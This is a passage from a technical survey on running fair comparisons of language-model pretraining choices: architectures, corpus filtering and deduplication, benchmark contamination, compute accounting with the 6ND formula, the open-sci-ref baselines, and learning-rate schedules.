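ModernBERT, a BERT-type model released in December 2024, beat Microsoft's older DeBERTaV3 on several benchmarks in tests run by ModernBERT's developers. They had trained it on two trillion tokens but did not release the text, so nobody could tell whether the lead came from the new design or from the data.

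In 2025 Antoun, Sagot and Seddah trained ModernBERT from scratch on the same French text that they had used to train a model with DeBERTaV3's design. The DeBERTaV3 design scored higher and learned more from the same number of examples. ModernBERT's main advantage was speed in training and in use. Better-filtered training text made ModernBERT learn faster but hardly changed its final scores, which may mean that the benchmarks were too easy to show a difference.

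The experiment rules out the data as an explanation but does not isolate the effect of the network, because the two models also learn from different tasks. ModernBERT fills in blanks, while DeBERTaV3 learns to spot words that a smaller network has replaced. Readers of the published scores would have concluded that ModernBERT, the newer design, was more accurate, but it was not in this French test.

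### Objections to controlled comparisons

Critics point out that a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and Meister's data partly support this. About one pair of tokenizers in eight changed places in BPB between models of 596 million and 1.27 billion parameters. SuperBPE, for example, beat a simple form of byte-pair encoding by 0.008 at the smaller size and lost to it by 0.005 at the larger. Effects can also shrink as models grow. Adding Canon layers to GLA saved 62% of the training tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. In the ordinary Transformer, the saving did not decline in this way.

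The usual response is to screen candidates with small runs, then compare the best few again near the intended size. Training for longer may be less of a problem than changing the size. When Meister continued five of the runs for another 10 billion tokens, their ranking by BPB stayed the same.

Another objection is that nobody can tune two versions equally well. The designer of a new method knows it better than the baseline, and a range of learning rates that suits one version may not suit the other. Neither Meister nor Altıntaş and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each tokenizer, so a tokenizer that works best with a different learning rate would look worse than it is. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the range they searched and every run in it. They can also check which version any remaining advantage favours. In Allen-Zhu's study, the linear models took more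 training steps than the Transformers, and the smaller linear models had three learning rates to choose from instead of two. Because of these advantages, the linear models' failure to find birth years is more convincing, and their lead on standard benchmarks is less convincing.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. The main difference between Gated DeltaNet and GLA is that Gated DeltaNet reads what its memory already holds before writing to it. The table shows each design's average over the 13 benchmarks.

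| Parameters | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | GLA with Canon layers | Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

Gated DeltaNet leads at every size without Canon layers, but its lead almost disappears with them. A researcher who had only compared the models without Canon layers would have attributed the lead to Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory. Allen-Zhu infers that much of what this memory adds is easier access to neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers provide more simply.

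The remedy is to test the changes in every combination, as Yavuz and colleagues did with their four ways of building a vocabulary. But five changes with two options each make 32 combinations, and three seeds for each make 96 runs. In practice researchers have to choose pairs of changes they have some reason to think will interact, such as two components that both pass information between neighbouring tokens.

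## Comparing training data and filtering rules

Finished corpora, like existing tokenizers, differ in many ways at once because each results from many decisions. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, and their makers process its raw pages in much the same steps, but a small change at one step affects every later one.

### From raw web pages to a corpus

Common Crawl stores web pages as HTML code, so the first step is to extract the text. An extractor tries to keep the article and drop the menus, advertisements and footers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies with the output of two extractors, trafilatura and resiliparse. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on each version and combined 22 benchmarks into one score, where 0 means guessing and 100 is perfect. The models scored 20.7 with the ready-made text,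 24.1 with resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura.

Two extractors can score equally well and still produce different corpora. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran three extractors on the same pages and applied identical filters to each version. Different pages passed for each extractor, presumably because the filters act on the extracted text rather than the original page.

Next, a small classifier, usually built with the fastText library, scores how likely each document is to be in a given language. FineWeb, Hugging Face's public English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, keeps documents with an English score of at least 0.65, and *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% pass. *CuraWeb* (2026) sets the limit at 0.5, which probably lets in more pages with mixed languages or little running text.

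Makers of training datasets choose how to detect duplicates and whether to look for them within each Common Crawl snapshot or across all of them. Exact methods delete only identical texts, while fuzzy methods such as MinHash give each document a short fingerprint and delete those whose fingerprints nearly match. *CuraWeb*'s makers removed exact copies across twelve years of snapshots, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. FineWeb's makers removed near-copies only within each snapshot, so a page that Common Crawl captured in ten snapshots can appear ten times and get more weight in training. The developers of the Laguna models also removed duplicates only within snapshots. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this raised scores on knowledge benchmarks because pages that recur across snapshots are more likely to contain relevant facts.

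| Corpus | Extractor | Language rule | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | trafilatura | Highest score for any language at least 0.65 | Near-copies, repeated passages, and addresses revisited in other snapshots |
| FineWeb | trafilatura | English score at least 0.65 | Near-copies within each snapshot |
| CuraWeb | resiliparse | English score above 0.5 | Exact copies across all snapshots, as a first pass |
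| Laguna web data | Developers' own | A different classifier, GlotLID, with a second as a fallback | Near-copies within each snapshot |

Rule-based filters then remove text with obvious faults, such as heavy repetition. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also describes deleting individual lines, such as navigation buttons and social media counters. The older C4 corpus kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. FineWeb adopted C4's other rules but not this one, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that removing duplicates, applying C4's rules and adding some custom rules each raised benchmark scores.

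A quality classifier scores every remaining document. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained to imitate Llama 3 70B's ratings of sample pages for educational value. Li and colleagues instead trained a fastText classifier to tell 200,000 "good" documents from 200,000 ordinary web pages. The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. Replacing Wikipedia articles with a mixture of chatbot instructions and answers and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations raised the combined score of models with 7 billion parameters from 35.7 to 41.0.

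The last decision is how much data to keep. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens if the minimum educational score is 3, and 5.4 trillion if it is 2. With Li and colleagues' classifier, keeping the top 10% of documents gave 41.0, the top 15% gave 39.8 and the top 20% gave 38.7.

The name of a corpus often doesn't show these choices. The public part of RefinedWeb has 500 to 600 billion tokens. DCLM-RefinedWeb, which Li and colleagues made with RefinedWeb's rules but a different extractor, has 24 trillion tokens and still contains many near-duplicates. The Common Crawl portion of Dolma, Ai2's corpus, shrank from 3 trillion tokens in version 1.6 to 1.2 trillion in version 1.7. Anyone reporting a comparison should therefore give the corpus's repository, commit hash and subset, as they would for a model.

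### One raw pool, many filters

*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM, is an ongoing competition to filter training data. Li and colleagues released a pool of 240 trillion tokens, containing all of Common Crawl before 2023, and fixed the network, training code and settings. Participants choose which documents to keep, train a model on them and run 53 tests. The competition has five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters, which takes 26 hours to train on one NVIDIA H100 processor, to one with 6.9 billion, which takes 7,300 hours. At each scale, the pool holds 57 times as many tokens as the training run uses, so a filter can discard 98% of the text without the model having to train on any of it twice.

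Every model's training data comes from the same raw pages, which allows a direct comparison of the filters. The table shows results for models with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Filter, applied after RefinedWeb's rules | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Pages that many other pages link to (top 20%) | 26.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| A language model's judgement of whether a page is useful | 28.6 |
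| Low perplexity under a small model trained on books, papers and Wikipedia | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The simple fastText classifier performed best, and Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents it scored highest as a corpus called DCLM-Baseline. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of this corpus scored 50.8% on MMLU, against 37.3% for the same model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

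The effect of adding data sources depended on the dataset they were added to. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources raised the score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points but lowered the score of one trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2. Li and colleagues mostly varied one step at a time and used one tokenizer for most runs. They could not explore how much results vary between runs, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

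A fixed training recipe can also favour one corpus over another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on DCLM's data and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM's data won at one learning rate, and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. Their simplified explanation looks at a single training step, which changes the loss on test text by about

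−η (g_test · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where η is the learning rate, g and g_test are the gradients (the directions in which the loss rises fastest) for the training and test text, and H describes how sharply the loss curves. The first part measures how far learning from the training text also helps on the test text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so at higher rates it can reverse the order of two corpora.

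Wang and colleagues argue that the best corpus is the one that performs best when settings are tuned separately for each corpus, as in a real training run. Such tuning takes a lot of compute, so they propose training the small models at a learning rate at least thirty times lower than usual, which leaves mainly the first part. Across 23 corpora, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from separately tuned models eight times as large. They ranked corpora by loss only on the Pile's validation set, so the method may favour corpora that resemble the Pile.

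Li and colleagues had found that gains from better data were largely independent of the training settings. The two results are compatible if large differences between corpora remain when the settings change, while close variants change rank.

### Do small runs pick the right corpus?

Developers usually test corpora on small models and assume that the best corpus for a small model will also be best for a large one. Li and colleagues checked this on ten datasets. The scores of models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with 6.9 billion parameters. For models with 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation with the 6.9-billion-parameter models was 0.98.

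Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the larger test in *DataDecide*. They compared 25 finished corpora rather than filtering one pool. The corpora included C4, versions of Dolma, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, some with stricter filters or in mixtures. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds and 100 training tokens per parameter. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours. Finished corpora differ in many ways at once, so this design is better for choosing a corpus than for identifying which filtering step made it good.

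The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Magnusson and colleagues counted how often the corpus that won a pair at a small model size also won at a billion parameters, judging by the average of the ten OLMES benchmarks. With 150-million-parameter models, the winner was the same about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size takes roughly 2% as much compute as training the large one, because it has 15% of the parameters and trains on 15% of the tokens.

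Small models predicted full-size results much better on some benchmarks than on others. ARC-Easy gave consistent predictions at a hundred-thousandth of the full-size compute. HellaSwag needed far more, and BoolQ was useless until the models were nearly full size. A benchmark predicts well if its scores vary widely between corpora and little between seeds. At small sizes, measuring the probability of the correct answer worked better than measuring accuracy. It made over 80% of pairs of corpora predictable on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests with 0.01% of the compute. Close to full size, accuracy worked better. Fitting scaling laws to several small sizes did no better than ranking the corpora at one size.

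Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used the same models in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They had Llama 3.3 70B write solutions to the benchmark questions, then checked how often the next token in that text was among each small model's five most likely guesses. With extra weight on common tokens, this measure ranked over 85% of pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. They picked it as the best of 80 measures after seeing the results on these 25 corpora, so it might do worse on new ones.

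However, a small run can order a high share of pairs correctly and still lead to a bad choice. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, gives the extreme case, in which a small run ranks the 24 better corpora correctly but puts the worst one first. Only 24 of the 300 pairs are then wrong, so accuracy is 92%, higher than at any of the 13 smaller sizes. Yet a team that chose the top-ranked corpus would lose 7.6 points, the whole gap between the best and worst corpora.

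Viola then checked whether the best corpus at each smaller size was still close to the best at a billion parameters. It was within one point of the best for only four of the 13 sizes. One point is a strict test given the noise between seeds, and the checkpoints available for one size stopped at 41% of their training. Small runs are therefore safer for discarding bad corpora than for choosing among the best ones.

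### Choosing documents that resemble the test

Adjusting a filter until benchmark scores rise fits the filter to the benchmark. Li and colleagues did this indirectly when they tried several sets of good examples and kept the set that gave the best scores. A group that included researchers at Apple did it openly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) first converts benchmark questions and ten million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank for any question. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of documents and can then quickly filter the whole pool.

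The group trained more than 500 models. Some were trained on text that BETR had selected by targeting ten standard benchmarks. Models trained on other filtered corpora needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. To test for breadth, the group also used 39 other benchmarks, both as an alternative target for selection and to evaluate the models. The table shows average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

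| Filter | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The filter aimed at the ten benchmarks scored 1.7 points higher than DCLM-Baseline on those benchmarks and 2.1 points lower on the others. Even the second column is not a neutral test, because the 39 benchmarks come from the collection that Li and colleagues used while developing DCLM-Baseline, and the BETR filter aimed at them was built with access to their test questions.

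Choosing training data to resemble a single benchmark had far larger effects. In shorter runs, a model trained on data resembling HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, while one trained on data resembling MMLU scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU.

This is not cheating, because the filters for the ten benchmarks used only their training questions, which are separate from the test questions. Using the test questions instead hardly changed the average (62.4 against 62.3). The models had become better at that kind of question. A developer who wants a model for school science can legitimately improve it by choosing documents that resemble school science questions, and the benchmark still measures that improvement.

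If one team has fitted its filter to MMLU and another has not, their MMLU scores are no longer a good measure of which corpus produces the more capable model overall. Teams should therefore say which benchmarks they looked at while designing a filter, and compare corpora on tests that neither team used in designing its filter. Ai2's four held-out benchmarks for Olmo 3 served a similar purpose.

The best threshold also became looser as training compute grew. At about 10²⁰ operations, keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best, while beyond 10²³ the best share was about 30%. A developer who tunes the threshold on small models is therefore likely to filter too strictly for a large one. Likewise, a comparison of two filters at a single threshold and model size may not hold at others.

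### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers occur in the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 5% of a test and would otherwise score 60%, it scores 62%. That two-point gain is as large as many of the score gaps between models trained on different corpora.

The usual check looks for n-grams, sequences of n words, that the training text and the test share. OpenAI used sequences of 8 to 13 words for GPT-3. Li and colleagues used a variant on DCLM-Baseline, flagging pages that contained a question from MMLU or HellaSwag and at least one of its answer options. They deleted the matching passages and retrained the model. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% and HellaSwag from 77.9% to 78.4%. With one run of each, these small rises are probably noise, but if copied questions had helped much, the scores would have fallen. In the BETR study, removing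 overlaps lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

These checks find only text that is nearly word for word the same. For example, one ARC question asks about the main material of the Earth's core. A page that asks "What is the middle of our planet mostly made of?" and answers "iron", or a Spanish translation of the question, gives the model the same help without sharing a long run of words with the original. In 2023 Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on three benchmarks, and n-gram checks did not detect the reworded questions. This is close to a worst case because the model was deliberately trained on the questions, whereas in ordinary pre-training a few reworded questions are scattered among trillions of tokens.

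New questions give a better estimate of ordinary score inflation. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test set. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems for some models and hardly at all for many of the strongest. Because the inflation varied between models, it distorts a comparison more than an equal increase for every model would.

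The training data of models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B is secret, so outsiders cannot search it for overlaps and have to rely on tests like this. If a model does as well on fresh questions as on the old ones, contamination probably contributed little to its score. A lower score on the fresh questions may only mean that they are harder, but it is good evidence of contamination if comparable models' scores do not fall too. A developer's assurance that it removed overlapping n-grams rules out copies, but paraphrases, translations or a filter fitted to the benchmark could still explain a high score. A lead of two or three points on an old public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one such model is more capable than another.

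### Text that language models rewrite

Strong corpora now combine filtered pages written by people with text from language models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a language model produced 1.9 trillion by rewriting web pages. The model rewrote the worst pages once and the best ones in five styles. Rewriting the best pages several times resembles a quality filter, since it raises the share of good pages in the corpus. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists large-scale synthetic text as one of the four main sources of that model's training data.

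Rewriting seems to help. Allen-Zhu cites NVIDIA's finding that 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC scored 3 points higher than the same models trained on DCLM's data, and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Nemotron-CC also uses its own filters and method of removing duplicates, so these gaps can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

A rewritten page may contain material that was not in the original, such as facts or reworded test questions from the rewriting model's own training data. BETR did not try to remove overlaps from Nemotron-CC, because n-gram matching cannot detect rephrased text. Corpus developers can make such text easier to check by naming the rewriting model and publishing its prompts and the original pages. Other researchers can then separate the effect of rewriting from that of the quality filter by training on four versions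 of the same pages: original and rewritten, each with and without the filter.

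## Matching training length, model size and compute

A better corpus, a longer training run or a larger network can each raise a model's scores. Published recipes usually differ in all three, so a fair comparison needs a measure of how much training each model received. Compute combines training length and model size in one figure. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication.

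### Six operations per parameter and token

Running a token forward through the network to get a prediction takes about two FLOPs per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as many. Training therefore costs about six FLOPs for every parameter and token:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting repeats. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a run of a trillion tokens,

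6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²² FLOPs

By the same formula, Qwen3-8B took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and Llama 3.1 8B at least 7.2 × 10²³, so Alibaba used up to two and a half times as much compute as Meta on a model of nearly the same size. Each company counted tokens with its own tokenizer, but this doesn't affect the compute comparison because the network does the same amount of computation per token however many letters the token covers.

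A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of processors, the running time, the processors' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. This share is typically 20% to 60% for language models, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025, a study for the European Commission's research centre). They cite earlier work in which the two methods usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. For estimating this compute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that is accurate to within 30%.

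### What the formula omits

The formula leaves out most of the computation used by attention, which grows with context length, the amount of text the model processes at once. In *open-sci-ref-0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained small models as reference baselines, which they later extended as open-sci-ref-0.02. Their throughput figures add 12 × layers × context length × network width for each token. The table gives the result for a context of 4,096 tokens.

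| Parameters | FLOPs per token by the formula (billions) | Attention (billions) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 0.78 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 0.4 billion | 2.4 | 1.11 | 46% |
| 1.3 billion | 7.9 | 2.42 | 31% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.2 | 2.42 | 24% |

The formula underestimates compute more for small models than for large ones, because the number of parameters in a layer rises with the square of the network's width, while the compute for attention rises only in proportion to it. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the formula's figure was about 6% below a detailed calculation. Long contexts increase the error. With a context of 16,384 tokens, attention almost doubles the compute for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In Nezhurina and colleagues' runs, the longer context raised the time for a trillion tokens from 19,164 to 27,549 processor-hours, although the formula gives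 the same compute for both.

For mixture-of-experts models, N should count only the parameters that work on any one token, because these models send each token through only a few of their many groups of weights, called experts. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and using all the parameters would give 18 times as much. Even the corrected figure understates the processor time needed, because moving tokens between experts takes time. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 100 comparisons between models with equal compute by the formula. Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many processor-hours as models with one, though better-tuned software might narrow the gap.

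Researchers also disagree about whether N includes the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. The European Commission counts all parameters, while *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) leaves the embeddings out. The choice changes the estimate by almost a quarter for the smallest open-sci-ref model and by 6% for the largest. The factor of six also varies with the type of network, from about 5 to 8 according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of training.

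The formula covers only the final run. Developers also use compute on runs that fail and on searches for good settings. A single tuning run with 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens takes 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so ten of them would add more than a third to the compute of the trillion-token run above. The European Commission lets developers leave out exploratory experiments, which makes sense because its compute threshold is meant to track what a model can do. These experiments still matter when comparing two recipes, because a recipe that needs a long search takes more compute to use. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests dividing the compute for such experiments by the number of later training runs that reuse the result.

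The compute used to generate synthetic text is the hardest to assign. The model that generates the text uses about two FLOPs per parameter for every token, and it is often much larger than the model trained on that text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes training a 600-million-parameter model to call software tools. Two versions of a 12-billion-parameter model generated 578 million tokens of examples, and the small model then trained on about 1.5 billion tokens, including some repeats and other text. By the formula, generation took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and training 5.4 × 10¹⁸. Counting only training compute would miss about 70% of the total.

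Erben and colleagues recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text, partly so that a company that generates its own is not at a disadvantage to one that buys it. The European Commission decided to count it if the text isn't public, including text the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. When comparing recipes, it is simplest to report training compute and generation compute separately.

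Published models are also hard to compare by compute because developers disclose different parts of their training. *Limite 1B* (2026) plots its own model against others by compute and lists what each figure covers. For MiniCPM5 2B, it counts only a later stage of a trillion tokens, not the pre-training before it. For Qwen3.5, it assumes the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Such a plot can show a tenfold difference in compute, but not reliably a twofold one.

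### The open-sci-ref baselines

One way to avoid these problems is to train a set of models under a single recipe and publish everything, so that anyone can compare a new model with them. Version 0.02 of open-sci-ref covers four model sizes (0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters), nine corpora and budgets of 50 billion, 300 billion and a trillion tokens. Only the three strongest conventional corpora have trillion-token runs. Every model uses the same kind of network and the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The team ran 11 tests on each model with EleutherAI's lm-eval harness, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, and averaged the scores. The weights, intermediate checkpoints, logs and code are public.

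Nezhurina and colleagues tuned the recipe on two corpora, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and applied it unchanged to all the others. They argue that tuning for each corpus separately would mix up text quality with tuning effort. The scores therefore measure how each corpus does under this one recipe, which may suit C4 and FineWeb-Edu better than the rest. The table shows the average scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The fourth column gives the range of ranks a corpus takes at 300 billion tokens when any one of the 11 tests is left out.

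| Corpus | Average, 300 billion tokens | Rank | Rank with one test left out | Average, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC (high-quality part) | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.59 | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.57 | 3 | 3–4 | 0.60 |
| MixtureVitae | 0.56 | 4 | 3–7 | – |
| HPLT 2.0 (English) | 0.56 | 5 | 4–5 | – |
| SlimPajama | 0.55 | 6 | 5–6 | – |
| The Pile | 0.54 | 7 | 6–7 | – |
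| Comma 0.1 | 0.50 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Common Corpus (English) | 0.47 | 9 | 9 | – |

The top two and bottom two places don't depend on the choice of tests, but the order in the middle does. The analysis doesn't cover variation between seeds, which could easily reverse gaps of 0.01.

The scores also depend on the version of the study. DCLM-Baseline at a trillion tokens averaged 0.57 in version 0.01 and 0.64 in version 0.02. More than half of the rise comes from MMLU (0.24 to 0.40) and CommonsenseQA (0.19 to 0.47), where a model must name the letter of the right answer. The earlier scores on both are close to chance, so a small change can raise the average by several hundredths if the model is close to learning the letter format. Comparisons with these baselines should take all figures from one version.

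### Comparing outside models with the baselines

Nezhurina and colleagues also plotted several well-known base models on the same scale of compute, including SmolLM2, a small open model from Hugging Face, and EuroLLM, a European family of models trained on many languages.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 31.2 | 0.68 |
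| open-sci-ref 1.7B, Nemotron-CC | 1 | 10.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 162 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11 | 112 | 0.66 |
| DCLM-1B | 4 | 33.6 | 0.66 |
| open-sci-ref 1.7B, FineWeb-Edu | 0.3 | 3.06 | 0.57 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 4 | 40.8 | 0.52 |

The best open-sci-ref model matches SmolLM2 with about an eleventh of the compute. This is equivalent to only a modest difference in score, because scores rise slowly with compute. The model trained on Nemotron-CC gained only 0.03 when its training increased from 300 billion to a trillion tokens. At that rate, eleven times the compute would add about 0.06. The comparison also leaves out the compute NVIDIA used to generate the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC.

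Models with the same average score can have different strengths. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 0.09 higher than the best open-sci-ref model on MMLU and 0.16 higher on CommonsenseQA, but lower on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA.

EuroLLM-1.7B scores 0.05 lower than the FineWeb-Edu model, which was trained with a thirteenth of the compute. At least half of EuroLLM's training text was English, so it was trained on more than six times as many English tokens. In version 0.01, Nezhurina and colleagues took this as a sign that mixing languages can substantially weaken a model's English. They are more careful in version 0.02, noting that EuroLLM differs in too many ways to isolate the effect of its languages.

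They describe all the comparisons with outside models as orientation rather than controlled evidence, for the same reason. The outside models have their own tokenizers, network details, data, filters and training recipes, and any of these could explain a gap. The tests are also mostly in English, which puts a multilingual model at a disadvantage. It is also unclear whether the scoring was identical. The team applied a length correction to its own models' answers on five tests and doesn't mention one for the outside models, whose scores are the same as in version 0.01. Different scoring rules for multiple-choice answers can move a result by several points, so a lead of 0.01 over SmolLM2 means only that the two models are about level.

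The baselines are still useful as a check. If a team trains a model with 10²² FLOPs and it scores 0.55 on these tests, the team knows that a public recipe does much better with the same compute and can look for a fault before publishing. The Munich survey of 2020 called for a shared corpus for this purpose, and open-sci-ref provides nine shared corpora.

### Why a weak small model makes a family look scalable

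Developers often plot a model family's scores against compute and use the slope to judge how much the recipe will gain from more compute. This is misleading when the smallest model is poor, because its low score makes the slope steeper. Suppose two families each have one model at 10²² FLOPs and one at 10²³. If their larger models score the same, the family with the worse small model will have the steeper slope.

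| Family | Score at 10²² | Score at 10²³ | Gain | Straight line extended to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Family A is behind family B at both sizes trained so far, but it seems to scale twice as well and to overtake B at the next size. Its line is steep because its small model is weak. If A's developers had trained that model well enough to reach 0.64, the gain would be 0.06 and A would look like the less scalable family.

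EuroLLM's scores rise steeply from its 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 9-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model scores well below open-sci-ref models trained with less compute, and about the same as SmolLM2's 360-million-parameter version. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the steepness can partly reflect this weak starting point rather than a recipe that scales well. Readers could not see this without the reference models on the same plot.

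Extending trend lines far beyond the data adds to the risk of a wrong conclusion. *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley et al., 2023) compared a GPT-style model with a faster version of the kind of recurrent network that ELMo used. The GPT-style model predicted text better at every budget tested, up to 96 hours on one processor. The recurrent model's trend line was steeper, and the two lines would cross at roughly 50,000 hours. That is about 500 times the largest budget tested, so the crossing point is a guess. It is safer to train each family at three or more sizes, tune each size properly, and draw conclusions only about the range covered.

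### MixtureVitae's rise in the ranking

A ranking of corpora at one model size may not hold at another, as the small runs of *DataDecide* showed. The clearest case in open-sci-ref is MixtureVitae, a corpus built mostly from permissively licensed text, with added instructions and reasoning examples. With 300 billion training tokens, it ranked eighth of the nine corpora for 0.13-billion-parameter models, seventh at 0.4 billion, fifth at 1.3 billion and fourth at 1.7 billion, so a team that tested only the smallest size would probably have discarded it.

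The ranking of six established corpora, by contrast, hardly changed with model size. The rank correlation between any two sizes was at least 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. With MixtureVitae and Comma included, the correlation between the smallest and largest models fell to 0.74.

At 1.7 billion parameters, MixtureVitae has closed the gap with FineWeb-Edu to 0.01 on average, mainly because it scores higher on CommonsenseQA (0.49 against 0.21) and MMLU (0.39 against 0.26). On the other nine tests it is behind by 0.05 on average, and it trails on eight of the 11 tests overall. Without CommonsenseQA, it drops from fourth place to seventh.

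The instruction examples in MixtureVitae probably teach models to answer in the letter format, a skill that very small models seem unable to learn from any corpus. If so, the rise reflects a real improvement, but only in that skill. These results give developers a reason to choose MixtureVitae if they want a model that handles multiple-choice questions early in training, but not if they want better general text prediction.

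### Learning-rate schedules and intermediate checkpoints

Many developers publish checkpoints from the middle of a run, but a checkpoint saved after a trillion tokens of a longer run is not equivalent to another model's finished trillion-token run. Training runs normally lower the learning rate towards the end. A high rate lets the model learn quickly but keeps its weights fluctuating, and lowering the rate lets them settle, which sharply reduces the loss.

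Pre-training runs usually follow a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate rises to a peak during a short warm-up and then follows a cosine curve down to about a tenth of the peak. The shape of the schedule depends on the planned length of the run. If one run is planned for one trillion tokens and another for two trillion, then after one trillion tokens the first has finished at a tenth of its peak rate, while the second is halfway down the curve, at 55% of its peak. The second model's loss will be higher at that point, although both have seen the same text. Comparing them there would make the shorter run look better only because of its schedule.

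Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found that for small models, the best model at every length they checked came from the learning-rate schedule planned for that length. Continuing a finished run doesn't help much, because the final learning rate is too low for fast learning, and raising it again makes the loss jump. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, confirmed the result for models with 150 and 300 million parameters. They tuned a separate cosine run for each length, from about 20 training tokens per parameter up to 32 times that, and the intermediate checkpoints of the longer runs were clearly worse than the finished shorter runs.

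The problem can arise by accident. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that write by repeatedly revising a whole passage, describes runs with two learning-rate schedules. One was set to 2,000 steps. The other had no length set, so the software defaulted to a trillion tokens, or more than 20 million steps. At step 2,000, the first schedule has cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak, while the second is still warming up, at about a tenth of its peak. The paper warns that checkpoints from the two schedules are not interchangeable, and compares models only within the same schedule.

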